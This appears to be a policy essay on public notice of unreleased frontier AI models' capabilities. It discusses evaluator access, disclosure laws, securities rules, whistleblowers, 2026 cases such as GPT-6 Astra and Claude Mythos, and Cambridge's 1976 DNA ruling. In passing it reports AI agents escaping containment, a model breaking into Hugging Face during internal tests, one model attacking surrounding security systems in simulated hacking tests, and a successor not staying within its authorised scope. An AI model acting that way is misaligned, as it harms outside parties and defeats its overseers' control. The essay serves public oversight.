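In Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee complained that the terms of access made evaluators justify in advance why each piece of information they wanted to publish was closely connected to the risk of misalignment. Evaluators had to plan their argument before they saw the evidence. They could ask whether a model's architecture let it think in "neuralese", an internal code that people can't read, and all four companies said that theirs did not. They could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on anything odd. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's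 security without its blueprints, by asking the owners if they knew of any unlocked doors.

The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything. For months, only a very small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. When a wider range of people saw it, they raised many considerations the group had missed.

This approach works better for known dangers than for unexpected ones. The questionnaire will not reveal an ability that nobody at METR thinks to ask about, and an unexpected ability may be what the public most needs to hear about. METR's own tests reduce the problem because they do not depend on the companies' answers, and an open-ended challenge can reveal something that nobody was looking for.

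METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, published in June 2025, describes areas in which companies could be open about risk and specific technical questions METR would like them to answer. A standard public list has an advantage over privately negotiated questions because readers can see which questions a company has left unanswered.

METR came closer to giving a notice on November 5, 2026, when it published its study of the pace of Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had finished training them in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. If the study was the first public news of these models, it came three to four months after training ended for Model 2 and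 at most about two months after for Model 4. The delay for Model 2 is at the low end of Kokotajlo's guess about the disclosure lag, though the actual lag may be longer because a capability may first appear before training ends.

The study also led Ajeya Cotra, a METR staff member, to say publicly that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She had read her colleagues' findings alongside Anthropic's policy, and thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had reached the opposite conclusion in September, and METR's range of estimates is consistent with either. Readers could not check METR's analysis of what might slow the research down, because Anthropic had redacted it.

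If Cotra is right, the public heard about the crossing from an evaluator's employee, in a personal comment, before it heard from the company. An agreement between a company and an evaluator could settle in advance who announces a crossing if they disagree. Otherwise an evaluator has to weigh the value of speaking out against the risk that the company will not invite it back.

### Reports to governments

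Lawmakers can avoid this problem by making disclosure compulsory. The main laws in California, New York and the European Union require frontier developers to give officials a lot of information, but the public receives only some of it.

| Law | What reaches the public | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers' safety frameworks, a report on each new model by the time of its release, and from 2027 a yearly state summary of serious incidents that does not name companies | Frameworks must cover internal use. Developers also send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, which are exempt from public-records requests. |
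| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers' safety protocols, and yearly reports from a new state office | A serious incident may involve an internal model, but the developer reports it to the state, within 72 hours of determining that it happened. |
| The EU's AI Act | A list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the European Commission must publish and keep up to date | Mostly not. The Act's definition leaves out models used for research and development before they reach the market. |

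California's summaries of internal risk come closest to covering what a notice would, but citizens cannot request them. The yearly summary of incidents is public, but an incident from January could be a year old by the time the summary appears. Because there are so few large developers, readers may also be able to work out which company was responsible for an incident.

The EU list will name particular models, so it could in principle serve as notice. The Act presumes that a model has capabilities serious enough for the list if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, so officials may hear about a model while it is still in training. But a model can exceed the figure without having any new ability, and readers could not tell from the list whether a model could, for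 example, help someone make a weapon. The Commission must also protect trade secrets when it publishes the list.

Congress may replace the state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites Representative Lori Trahan's office as saying that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill she wrote with Jay Obernolte, would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The act would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent verification. Its effect on public notice would depend largely on whether "information about them" included models that a company had not released. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought that a combined package could reach a floor vote in December.

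### The Senate's disclosure bill

Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford introduced a narrower bill, the AI Systems Transparency Act, on September 24, 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would enforce the bill against certain AI companies. The four senators had earlier asked for public disclosure in a letter, which Britt published. They argued that disclosure would help outside evaluators assess a model's risks and help governments and consumers make better decisions.

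WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* lists what companies would have to disclose:

- the data that their models collect;
- their safeguards for children and adults;
- their measures to stop people misusing the systems and to stop the systems operating dangerously.

The bill covers closed and open-source models. Companies would have to update their disclosures when they released a new model or substantially changed an existing one.

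This list would help someone choosing a chatbot for a child, but it would reveal little about what unreleased models can do. It covers data and safeguards but not dangerous abilities, and the duty to update depends mainly on release. One could argue that a model in internal use is an "existing" model, so further training counts as a substantial change. A company would surely dispute that, but the sponsors could settle this by adding internal models to the text.

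A House bill from Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs would have the FTC write transparency requirements for the large models on which other AI products are built, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. Before commercial deployment, developers would document their testing, training data and computing power, and describe the model's precautions for questions on subjects such as biological and nuclear weapons. Unlike the Senate bill, the House bill exempts fully open-source models. A company that kept a model for its own research would probably not have to tell the public anything under either bill.

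The FTC has long punished companies for misleading consumers, and it could readily act against a company that failed to publish a required document. But to show that a company had understated what its model could do, the FTC would need people who can test models, either its own staff or experts borrowed from another agency.

Neither chamber had made much progress by early October. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. The transparency bill was still a proposal, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027. On October 7, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework, which would have developers disclose "material" safety and security risks and report incidents that involve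 dangerous cyber capabilities. An unreleased model's new hacking ability could well be a material risk, so a law based on her framework might do more to inform the public than the Senate bill, if the disclosures were public.

### Securities filings

A company with publicly traded shares has to tell investors about its business, and anyone can read what it files. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have done this for years, and any other developer that listed its shares would have the same duties. In the United States, listed companies file annual and quarterly reports. They also file a short report within four business days of certain events, such as a major acquisition or a serious cyberattack, but a model crossing a capability threshold is not one of those events.

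Lawyers and executives check the text, and the chief executive must personally certify the annual and quarterly reports. An outside auditor checks the accounts but has no duty to test a model.

Whether a company has to mention an unreleased model depends largely on whether the information is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. Investors and citizens may disagree sharply about which models are important. A model that writes spreadsheets slightly better than its rivals could be worth billions in sales, while one that can help design a pathogen may bring in no money. The pathogen model might become material only because it could delay a launch or expose the company to lawsuits.

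A company can keep even material information secret for a while. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors cannot sue under the main antifraud rule over pure silence, only over an omission that makes a statement misleading. Under that rule, a company therefore takes less legal risk by saying nothing about its internal models than by describing them incompletely.

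Filings do contain a long section on risks, and investors can sue a company that describes an existing problem there as only possible. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Alphabet had warned of possible security failures without revealing that it had already discovered one. By the same reasoning, a developer might mislead investors if it wrote that its future models "could" acquire dangerous cyber abilities when one of its unreleased models already had them. The company could fix this by changing a few words in its next quarterly report, so the public might get its notice in the middle of a long document.

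Under another rule, a listed company that gives material information to selected investors or analysts generally has to make it public. An executive who told a fund manager about an unreleased model's abilities could therefore force the company to announce them. The rule does not cover disclosures to a regulator, or to an evaluator who has agreed to keep the information confidential.

### Employees who speak out

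An employee can warn the public when every other channel has failed. She may know about a model months before METR or an investor does, and she needs nobody's approval to speak. But unless she can share documents, the public has no evidence beyond her own account.

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and posted on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". WLRN treats this, along with the executives' own calls for a slowdown, as a reason lawmakers were under pressure to respond. The post was very effective as a warning, but it was a forecast about AI in general, and readers could not learn from it which model had gained which ability.

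Measurements may persuade people who have discounted insiders' warnings. The blogger thezvi observed that many people revised their expectations after METR's November study, although insiders had been saying for some time that what they knew pointed to very rapid progress. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible because METR gave an estimate with a stated range of error, while most insiders could only say they were worried.

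American law mainly protects employees who report to officials. SB 53 covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. These protections do not cover reports to journalists or the public. Federal securities rules similarly forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting a possible violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

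The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect more people, covering current and former employees who disclose violations of law or failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Senator Chris Coons' announcement of the bill, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), raises the same problem with confidentiality agreements as the 2024 open letter. The bill does not appear to have passed by September 2026, when ARI's letter still listed whistleblower protections among the measures deserving Congress's attention.

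Suppose an engineer learns that an unreleased model has crossed her company's threshold for cyberattacks. The company has added the safeguards it promised but has told nobody outside. It has broken no law and arguably has not failed to respond to a danger, so the bill might not protect her if she disclosed that the model had crossed the threshold. If the law required companies to notify the public, the company's silence would be a violation, and she would be protected if she reported it.

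## Notices that companies gave in 2026

No law clearly required frontier developers to tell the public in 2026 what their unreleased models could do. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so voluntarily, but the public learned about some of their other unreleased models from published mathematics, a newspaper report or people who talked to a journalist.

| Model | First internal use | Threshold finding | First public word | Release | Lag |
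|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Probably by February | Unknown | April, test results from Anthropic | Restricted access in April; held back until June | About one to three months from February to the notice |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before August 7 | August 6 for "cannot rule out"; by September 1 for Critical | August 7, from OpenAI | Began September 3 | Under a day from first finding to notice; 27 days from notice to release |
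| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | September 28, from the press | Planned for October, then shelved | Unknown |
| OpenAI's mathematical model | Unknown | Unknown | By October 6, through its results | None by November 24 | Unknown |
| Anthropic's "research" Claude | Unknown | Unknown | By November 24, through a proof | None by November 24 | Unknown |
| Anthropic's next model | Not yet trained | None | October 26, in a share filing | Unknown; pretraining due in January 2027 | Notice at least two months before training |

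### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic publicly described Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 while restricting access to it. The company disclosed benchmark results, a jump in cyber capability, and its own use of the model. Charnock and colleagues quote its statement that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". They add that Anthropic reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff who used it.

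The notice therefore came after internal use had begun, though it is hard to say how long after. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article critical of Anthropic, cites an October post on X in which Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. If Anthropic could have released the model in February, its staff were probably using it by then. On that assumption, the public waited one to three months for the notice, at or below the bottom of the range Kokotajlo guessed. The lag was longer if an earlier checkpoint already had the same hacking ability.

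Charnock and colleagues mention no named threshold in Anthropic's disclosure. A newspaper reader can easily understand that a model has become much better at hacking, but can't tell from this whether the change obliged Anthropic to do anything. If a company names the threshold a model has crossed, anyone can look up in the company's safety framework what it has promised to do next.

Organisations with access could try Mythos themselves, but everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's figures. The productivity figure was easy to misread as meaning that research was moving four times as fast, but METR later estimated that Anthropic's overall pace had risen to about 1.9 times by October, when the company also had newer models.

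### GPT-6 Astra: the first warning

OpenAI first warned the public about Astra on August 7, eleven days before its post on pacing model development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives unusually precise timing. OpenAI had tested the model over the previous few days and had concluded "last night", from the results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out the Critical level. So less than a day passed between OpenAI's decision (*t₂* in the earlier notation) and its announcement (*t₃*).

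When the capability first appeared is less clear. OpenAI called these its "latest" evaluations, so it had presumably run others. It later disclosed that it had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, so that training had been under way for some time. An earlier version of Astra may have had much of the same ability before anyone tested for it.

OpenAI was already using Astra internally. In the August post, it said it was pausing internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It had also begun to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. It did not say when this internal use had started or how many employees had access.

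OpenAI returned to the subject at release, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The section on Astra's internal deployment is less than a page long, while the chapter on how well people and software can monitor the model is almost thirty pages.

The August notice named the threshold and gave its full definition. It also gave readers a point of comparison, since OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. OpenAI listed the precautions it was taking:

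- isolated testing environments with restricted access to networks and tools;
- stronger protection for the weights;
- monitors that read the model's written reasoning and alert a security team that can interrupt it;
- tests by government agencies and selected AI safety organisations.

OpenAI published no test scores with this warning, so nobody outside the company could judge how close the decision had been. It said the finding was preliminary but did not say when it expected to know more.

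OpenAI had given a similar notice once before, in June 2025, when it described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold for biology. The notice about Astra was more specific because it concerned a particular model and a finding the company had just made.

OpenAI told the public about Astra's capabilities before the press did, but it was already under pressure to be open. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) notes that the announcement followed a Reuters report about further cases in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. Without that pressure, OpenAI might have waited longer.

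### GPT-6 Astra: the finding and the release

On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and this time it published evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen material about those flaws in training, so OpenAI also built a test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

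Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In each case, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack.

A strict reader could still question the finding. To reach Critical by this route, a model must be able to attack "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI described complete attacks on only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had further evidence that it did not publish, and it had good reason to leave out details that would help attackers. If it did interpret the threshold too broadly, it erred on the side of caution, because the finding led to stricter safeguards on Astra.

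Outsiders could check some of the evidence. OpenAI was reporting the two V8 flaws to V8's maintainers, who could confirm that they were real. The system card included evaluations of Astra's alignment by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

Ordinary customers had less chance of checking the finding, even after release. The published V8 results came from a version of Astra with special access for defensive security work, which OpenAI calls Daybreak Blue. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests and restricted its most advanced cyber abilities, so a customer who tried to test the Critical finding would mostly have been testing those restrictions.

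The Dukakis Institute, a think tank, praised OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest. But it pointed out that OpenAI had set the threshold, designed the scale and assessed the model, so outsiders could not compare the result with any other developer's. It proposed a registry that would list the systems that have crossed significant thresholds, the supporting evaluations, the tools each system can use and the safeguards it needs. Companies would also have to agree on common tests or definitions to make the entries comparable.

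OpenAI told its future customers about Astra's safeguards. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used tricks to get around its training, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also has further layers of protection beyond Astra's own refusals. The company warned that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits on access would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

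Company officials also briefed reporters on September 1. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that they promised to make Astra available "soon" to a limited group but would not be more specific. OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access two days later and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, mentioned the Critical level again at the top, so customers who had missed the earlier posts could still learn of it.

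OpenAI said at release that Astra was the first model for which other models had played a significant part in supervising the training. It had not mentioned this in its posts of August 7 or September 1, although people worried about AI building AI would want to know it early.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

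In a September 1 post, OpenAI said that it was training future versions of Astra and had restarted a large training run on August 28. GPT-6.1 may have come from that run. Readers learned that a successor was coming, but not what it could do or how it behaved.

In the same post, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date" and especially praised how well it kept to safety restrictions and the limits of its tasks. In one simulated hacking exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests without its usual cyber safeguards, so the figures do not describe normal use. Within four weeks, the press reported that the next version had failed to keep to similar limits.

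Greenblatt's case for regular reports depends partly on one model's results being decent evidence about the next model. GPT-6.1 is a reason not to rely on this too heavily, although the public doesn't know enough to say how far its behaviour differed from Astra's. OpenAI may also have judged the new model by a higher standard after the summer's incidents.

Nobody outside OpenAI could check the tests. The problem is more believable because OpenAI cancelled a planned release, giving up an opportunity to sell the model. But the public does not know when staff first used GPT-6.1, when the tests took place or whether staff kept using the model after OpenAI shelved it. The last question matters most for safety, since cancelling the release does not remove the risks of internal use.

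### The unreleased models of November

The public learned of some unreleased models through the work they produced. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. An Anthropic mathematician later used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 150 years.

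A proof is useful evidence of what a model can do because mathematicians can check it line by line without access to the model, whereas repeating a hacking test requires that access. However, the proof does not show how much people helped, how many attempts failed or how much computing power the work took. The company also chooses which results to publish.

An attentive reader could have inferred that both companies had models well ahead of the ones on sale, though neither was announcing that a model had crossed a threshold. METR's study of November 5 supported this inference about Anthropic by identifying three unreleased models, one of which may have been the "research" Claude. Pachocki's essay of November 22 gave a perplexity for a model that OpenAI had used on open mathematical problems.

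The clearest public statement about these models came from the press on November 24, seven weeks after OpenAI published its manuscripts. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. They said that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The sources described rapid gains in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, and said the companies had found the models very difficult to control in internal tests.

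Mills qualified these claims by reporting that the internal models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field. Her sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the control problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Readers of the report learned that two companies had a problem, but not which models were involved, which thresholds those models had crossed or when staff had begun using them. The report included no test results. The number of sources makes it unlikely that Mills was passing on one unhappy employee's opinion, but some sources worked outside the companies, and those familiar with the debate may not have tested the models themselves.

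The companies' replies supported parts of the account. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. In the quoted replies, neither spokesperson disputed that the unreleased models were much more powerful.

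Mills also described a debate about whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only inside the companies. Customers might then get products based on what the models discovered, but never the models themselves. Stix and colleagues had anticipated a similar situation in 2025.

### What Amodei confirmed

On November 30, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was surpassing human abilities in one field after another. He thought stopping its development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies needed to slow down enough to proceed safely.

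The most concrete news was Amodei's statement that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company did this because it had decided those models required better alignment and security than it then had. He said the delay was not a response to an incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred.

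Anthropic had already disclosed the delay. Tech Trenches points to the prospectus that the company filed on October 26, before it listed its shares. In the section on risks to investors, Anthropic said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to improve its protection against theft of the weights. A spokesperson also told Mills about a delay. The news had been public in the prospectus for five weeks, but it became widely known only when the chief executive wrote about it.

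Outsiders can't check the length of the delay, because Anthropic has given the months but not the days. Moving the start of training from November 20 to January 1 would be a delay of six weeks, while moving it from November 1 to January 31 would be a delay of 13. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside saw the original schedule or will see the training begin. It still argues that Anthropic postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

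This was the only notice of the year that clearly came before internal use, because the model did not yet exist. It resembled the warnings before training that Belfield had proposed, but left out the technical details and capability forecast he wanted.

Anthropic did more than postpone pretraining. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that these people came from the teams that make models more capable. Anthropic also began requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It continued smaller research projects during the delay and said it would postpone pretraining again if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

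Amodei revealed less about Anthropic's existing models. Tech Trenches reports that the company was holding some newer models back from general release until it had better filters against misuse, which supports part of what Mills's sources had told her. Amodei also wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor, but might be able to "in the near future". This is useful information about research automation, but readers would need to know how he defined building a successor to check the claim later. Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model* reports that Anthropic announced a finding about encryption the day after the essay.

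Another Anthropic measure could make it easier to give notice earlier. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will try not using it for research meant to make later models more capable. During that time, staff can study the model and, if they judge it safe for internal use, use it in security and safety research. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days at every frontier developer.

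If a company published its findings during such a wait, the public would hear about a model before that model began helping to build the next one. Astra's 27 days of warning show that a company can publish something useful in less time than the proposed wait.

Amodei proposed that companies assess a new model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and when they release it. According to Mynavi News, he also wants them to make serious incidents public. A law that required only these steps would ensure that companies recorded their findings at about the right time, but it would not require them to publish those findings.

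### Measured against notice at first observation

Ball and Kokotajlo wanted companies to notify the public when they first observed a novel and major capability under their own safety plans. OpenAI's August 7 notice came closest. The company published it within days of its tests, named its own threshold and did so before it was certain. If it had waited for the firm finding of September 1, the public would have had two days' warning before the release instead of 27.

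On August 7, OpenAI had arguably only failed to rule out a Critical capability, not observed one. If so, it did more than the standard required by giving notice. OpenAI later confirmed the finding, but one case is not enough to tell how often such warnings will be right.

Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos is harder to judge because Ball and Kokotajlo gave no deadline, and because it is uncertain when Anthropic first measured the jump in hacking ability. If it had the result in February, a delay until April is too long to count as notice at first observation, but if the decisive tests came in late March, Anthropic acted quickly.

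The standard might not have required any notice about GPT-6.1 Astra. The reported problem was that the model did not stay within its limits, but Ball and Kokotajlo's first measure covers capabilities, not behaviour, and a model can become less obedient without becoming more capable. Such a problem would fit better in the safety cases they also proposed, because a company can hardly argue that a model is safe to use without discussing whether it follows instructions.

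The standard also didn't cover the mathematical results, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no threshold for mathematics. OpenAI announced them anyway, presumably because it was proud of them.

OpenAI's cybersecurity scale also has no level above Critical. Astra has reached Critical, so a later model could be far better at hacking without crossing another threshold. The same problem would arise at any company whose best model had reached the top of its scale. A company could add higher levels, or promise to notify the public whenever an internal model scored a set amount higher than the last model it had announced on the same test.

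The notices were also tied to the companies' release plans. Anthropic gave some outsiders access to Mythos in the same month it described the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the first warning about Astra by writing on X that the company was working to make the model generally available. A company that intends to sell a model will have to describe it soon anyway, so it gives up relatively little by giving notice early. If it keeps the model for itself, it has much less reason to tell the public and may never have to publish a system card. In November, the most direct public account of such models came from people who spoke to a reporter, and it included no test scores.

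## Consent and the right to know

The notices of 2026 were voluntary, so OpenAI and Anthropic could decide what to leave out and could stop giving them at any time. Anyone who wants to make them mandatory has to explain why citizens are entitled to the information. Advocates have appealed to democracy, consent, the danger of secret power and the value of outside scrutiny. Each argument faces a serious objection. Two American precedents, a law on toxic chemicals and a dispute over genetic research, provide some evidence on whether the objections are right.

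### Deliberating about something nobody has heard of

Ball and Kokotajlo's main argument for notice has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI policy should come out of democratic deliberation, as frontier developers themselves say.
2. Citizens cannot deliberate about a capability if they do not know that it exists.
3. Unless developers tell them, citizens will often not know.
4. Therefore developers should tell them.

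The developers claim to support democratic policymaking, which makes the argument awkward for them to reject. But the argument does not depend on that claim, because citizens would still have to decide which laws should apply to a company that stopped making it.

Citizens can debate some questions in advance. California's legislators passed SB 53 without knowing about any particular hidden model, and people can decide what they would want done about an AI that designs viruses before anyone builds one. But citizens need notice to make more specific decisions, such as whether a company with such a model should keep using it, and to judge how urgent a general law is. The notice also has to come early. The 27 days of warning about Astra would have been enough time to hold a congressional hearing on a law but hardly enough to pass one.

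In a representative democracy, citizens leave most decisions to the people they elect. A company could brief those representatives in confidence, as intelligence agencies brief legislative committees on secret operations. Representatives could then see test results that would be dangerous to publish, and question the scientists who produced them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* describes a broader system in which companies report to selected bodies in government, industry and civil society, and adjust the detail for each recipient. To encourage honest participation, each company could pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually as it reported in good faith.

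Confidential briefings inform representatives but make it hard for them to use what they learn. A senator who hears about a dangerous model in a closed session cannot mention it in a speech, cite it to colleagues who weren't there or explain to voters why she changed her mind about a bill. At the next election, voters can't judge whether she acted well, because they don't know what she was told.

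Companies could also tell the public that a model has crossed a threshold and give officials the details. Someone who favours confidential briefing alone therefore has to explain why even the bare fact should stay secret. One reason might be a fear of helping attackers or rivals. The need for expertise is not a reason, since officials would have the same expert evidence either way.

Many Americans would also be reluctant to leave the matter to officials. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that majorities of every age group and education level doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI. Republicans are generally divided.

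### The comparison with the Manhattan Project

In the AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo claims that the leaders of the American atomic bomb project hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding, and that Stalin ended up better informed than Congress. He uses this example to argue that secrecy may hide a project from its overseers without hiding it from its adversaries. He expects the same with AI, with China as the main adversary.

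Most members of Congress voted to fund the Manhattan Project without knowing what the money was for, while Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence detailed information about the atomic bomb. The project is also an early example of briefing representatives in confidence. In 1944, War Department officials told a few congressional leaders about it, and those leaders helped get the funds approved without open debate. Congress as a whole never deliberated about whether to build the bomb.

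The comparison is less convincing about adversaries. Secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, a wartime ally with sympathisers inside the project, but Germany and Japan learned much less. A public announcement would have reached all three. Similarly, a notice about an AI model might reveal little to the Chinese government but still inform criminals and smaller states that have no spies in the company.

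In other ways, the case for telling the public is stronger for AI than it was for the bomb. Congress could have stopped the Manhattan Project by refusing to pay for it. Frontier developers get their money from investors and customers, so legislators would have to pass a law to stop them, which is difficult if the public sees no problem. The bomb also became public knowledge as soon as the United States used it, whereas a company could use an AI for research or hacking without outsiders noticing.

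Many people would still defend keeping the atomic bomb project secret in wartime. The project is good evidence that secret work can escape oversight, but people who think the secrecy was justified will not conclude from it that AI companies should be open.

### Consent to danger

The argument from consent concerns the people whom a model could harm:

1. It is wrong to expose people to serious danger without their consent.
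2. A dangerous model can endanger people outside the company before its release, because thieves could steal it or it could break into other systems.
3. People cannot consent to a danger they do not know about.
4. Therefore the company owes them notice.

OpenAI's models have already harmed outsiders, by breaking into Hugging Face during an internal test. The first premise is too broad, because drivers and airlines expose other people to some danger every day without asking them, and hardly anyone objects. The premise is more plausible if it covers only unusually grave dangers. A company's own capability threshold is a reasonable place to draw that line, because the company has said that a model beyond it could cause severe harm.

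A harder problem is that telling people about a danger is not the same as getting their consent. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who has refused, even after explaining the operation. When OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level, nobody outside the company had a chance to refuse. Asking each person would not work, because millions of people would be exposed to the same model and a single refusal would be enough to stop it. They could consent only collectively, through a law or a vote, and they would need to deliberate first, so to that extent the argument from consent depends on the argument from deliberation.

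But a warning can help even people who have no power to refuse. After OpenAI's August notice, a hospital could install overdue security updates and a bank could check its backups. How much people can do depends on the capability. They can partly defend themselves against hacking, but a household can do very little about a model that helps design a pathogen. If a model automates AI research, most people can only pressure politicians. The argument therefore makes a good case for a duty to warn, especially about dangers that people can prepare for. Full consent would also require someone with the authority to stop the work, and enough time and information to decide whether to stop it.

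### How Cambridge ruled on genetic research

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had that authority in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines DNA from different sources. Scientists disagreed about whether a modified organism could escape and make people ill, and people who lived near the laboratories took part in the decision. A year earlier, researchers had met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions among themselves. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* argues that the Asilomar meeting is a poor model for governing gene editing today.

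Cambridge residents did not learn about Harvard's recombinant DNA research through a formal notice. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written by critics of the research, says that some of Harvard's own biologists raised concerns and that an exposé in a local weekly newspaper helped bring about public hearings. At the second hearing, on July 7, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the experiments that federal guidelines classed as more dangerous. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* says the council later extended it by three months.

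The council also wanted a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members. In his letter to the council, City of Cambridge (1976), he explained why he had rejected two obvious choices. On a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two sides would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. A board of scientists would have been hard to assemble fairly, because the dispute was among scientists and most of those who understood it had already taken a side. He instead appointed a group of residents that included a structural engineer, a nun, a public health nurse, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. The board could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and safety reports.

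None of the members had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day (2026). They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would. In December they recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with some extra precautions. The council agreed by 9 votes to 0 in February 1977. Among other things, the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required:

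- weakened host organisms for all experiments at P3, the second-highest of four levels of containment;
- a community representative on each institution's safety committee;
- an investigation of any unusual illness among laboratory workers, with a report to the city.

The city could fine a laboratory $200 for each day it broke the rules, and could close it. The ordinance also banned any experiment that needed stricter containment than this.

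Cambridge's experience is encouraging for anyone who worries that the public lacks the knowledge to judge. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reported that the board was praised by both George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it. Meselson's only reservation was that the board's rules for P3 experiments seemed strict enough for work at the highest level. Time's *Doomsday* described the city's standards as only slightly stricter than the federal ones. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from recombinant DNA research anywhere since, so the residents' decision to allow it looks right. The decision followed a seven-month delay, which mainly affected MIT because Harvard's new laboratories were still months from completion.

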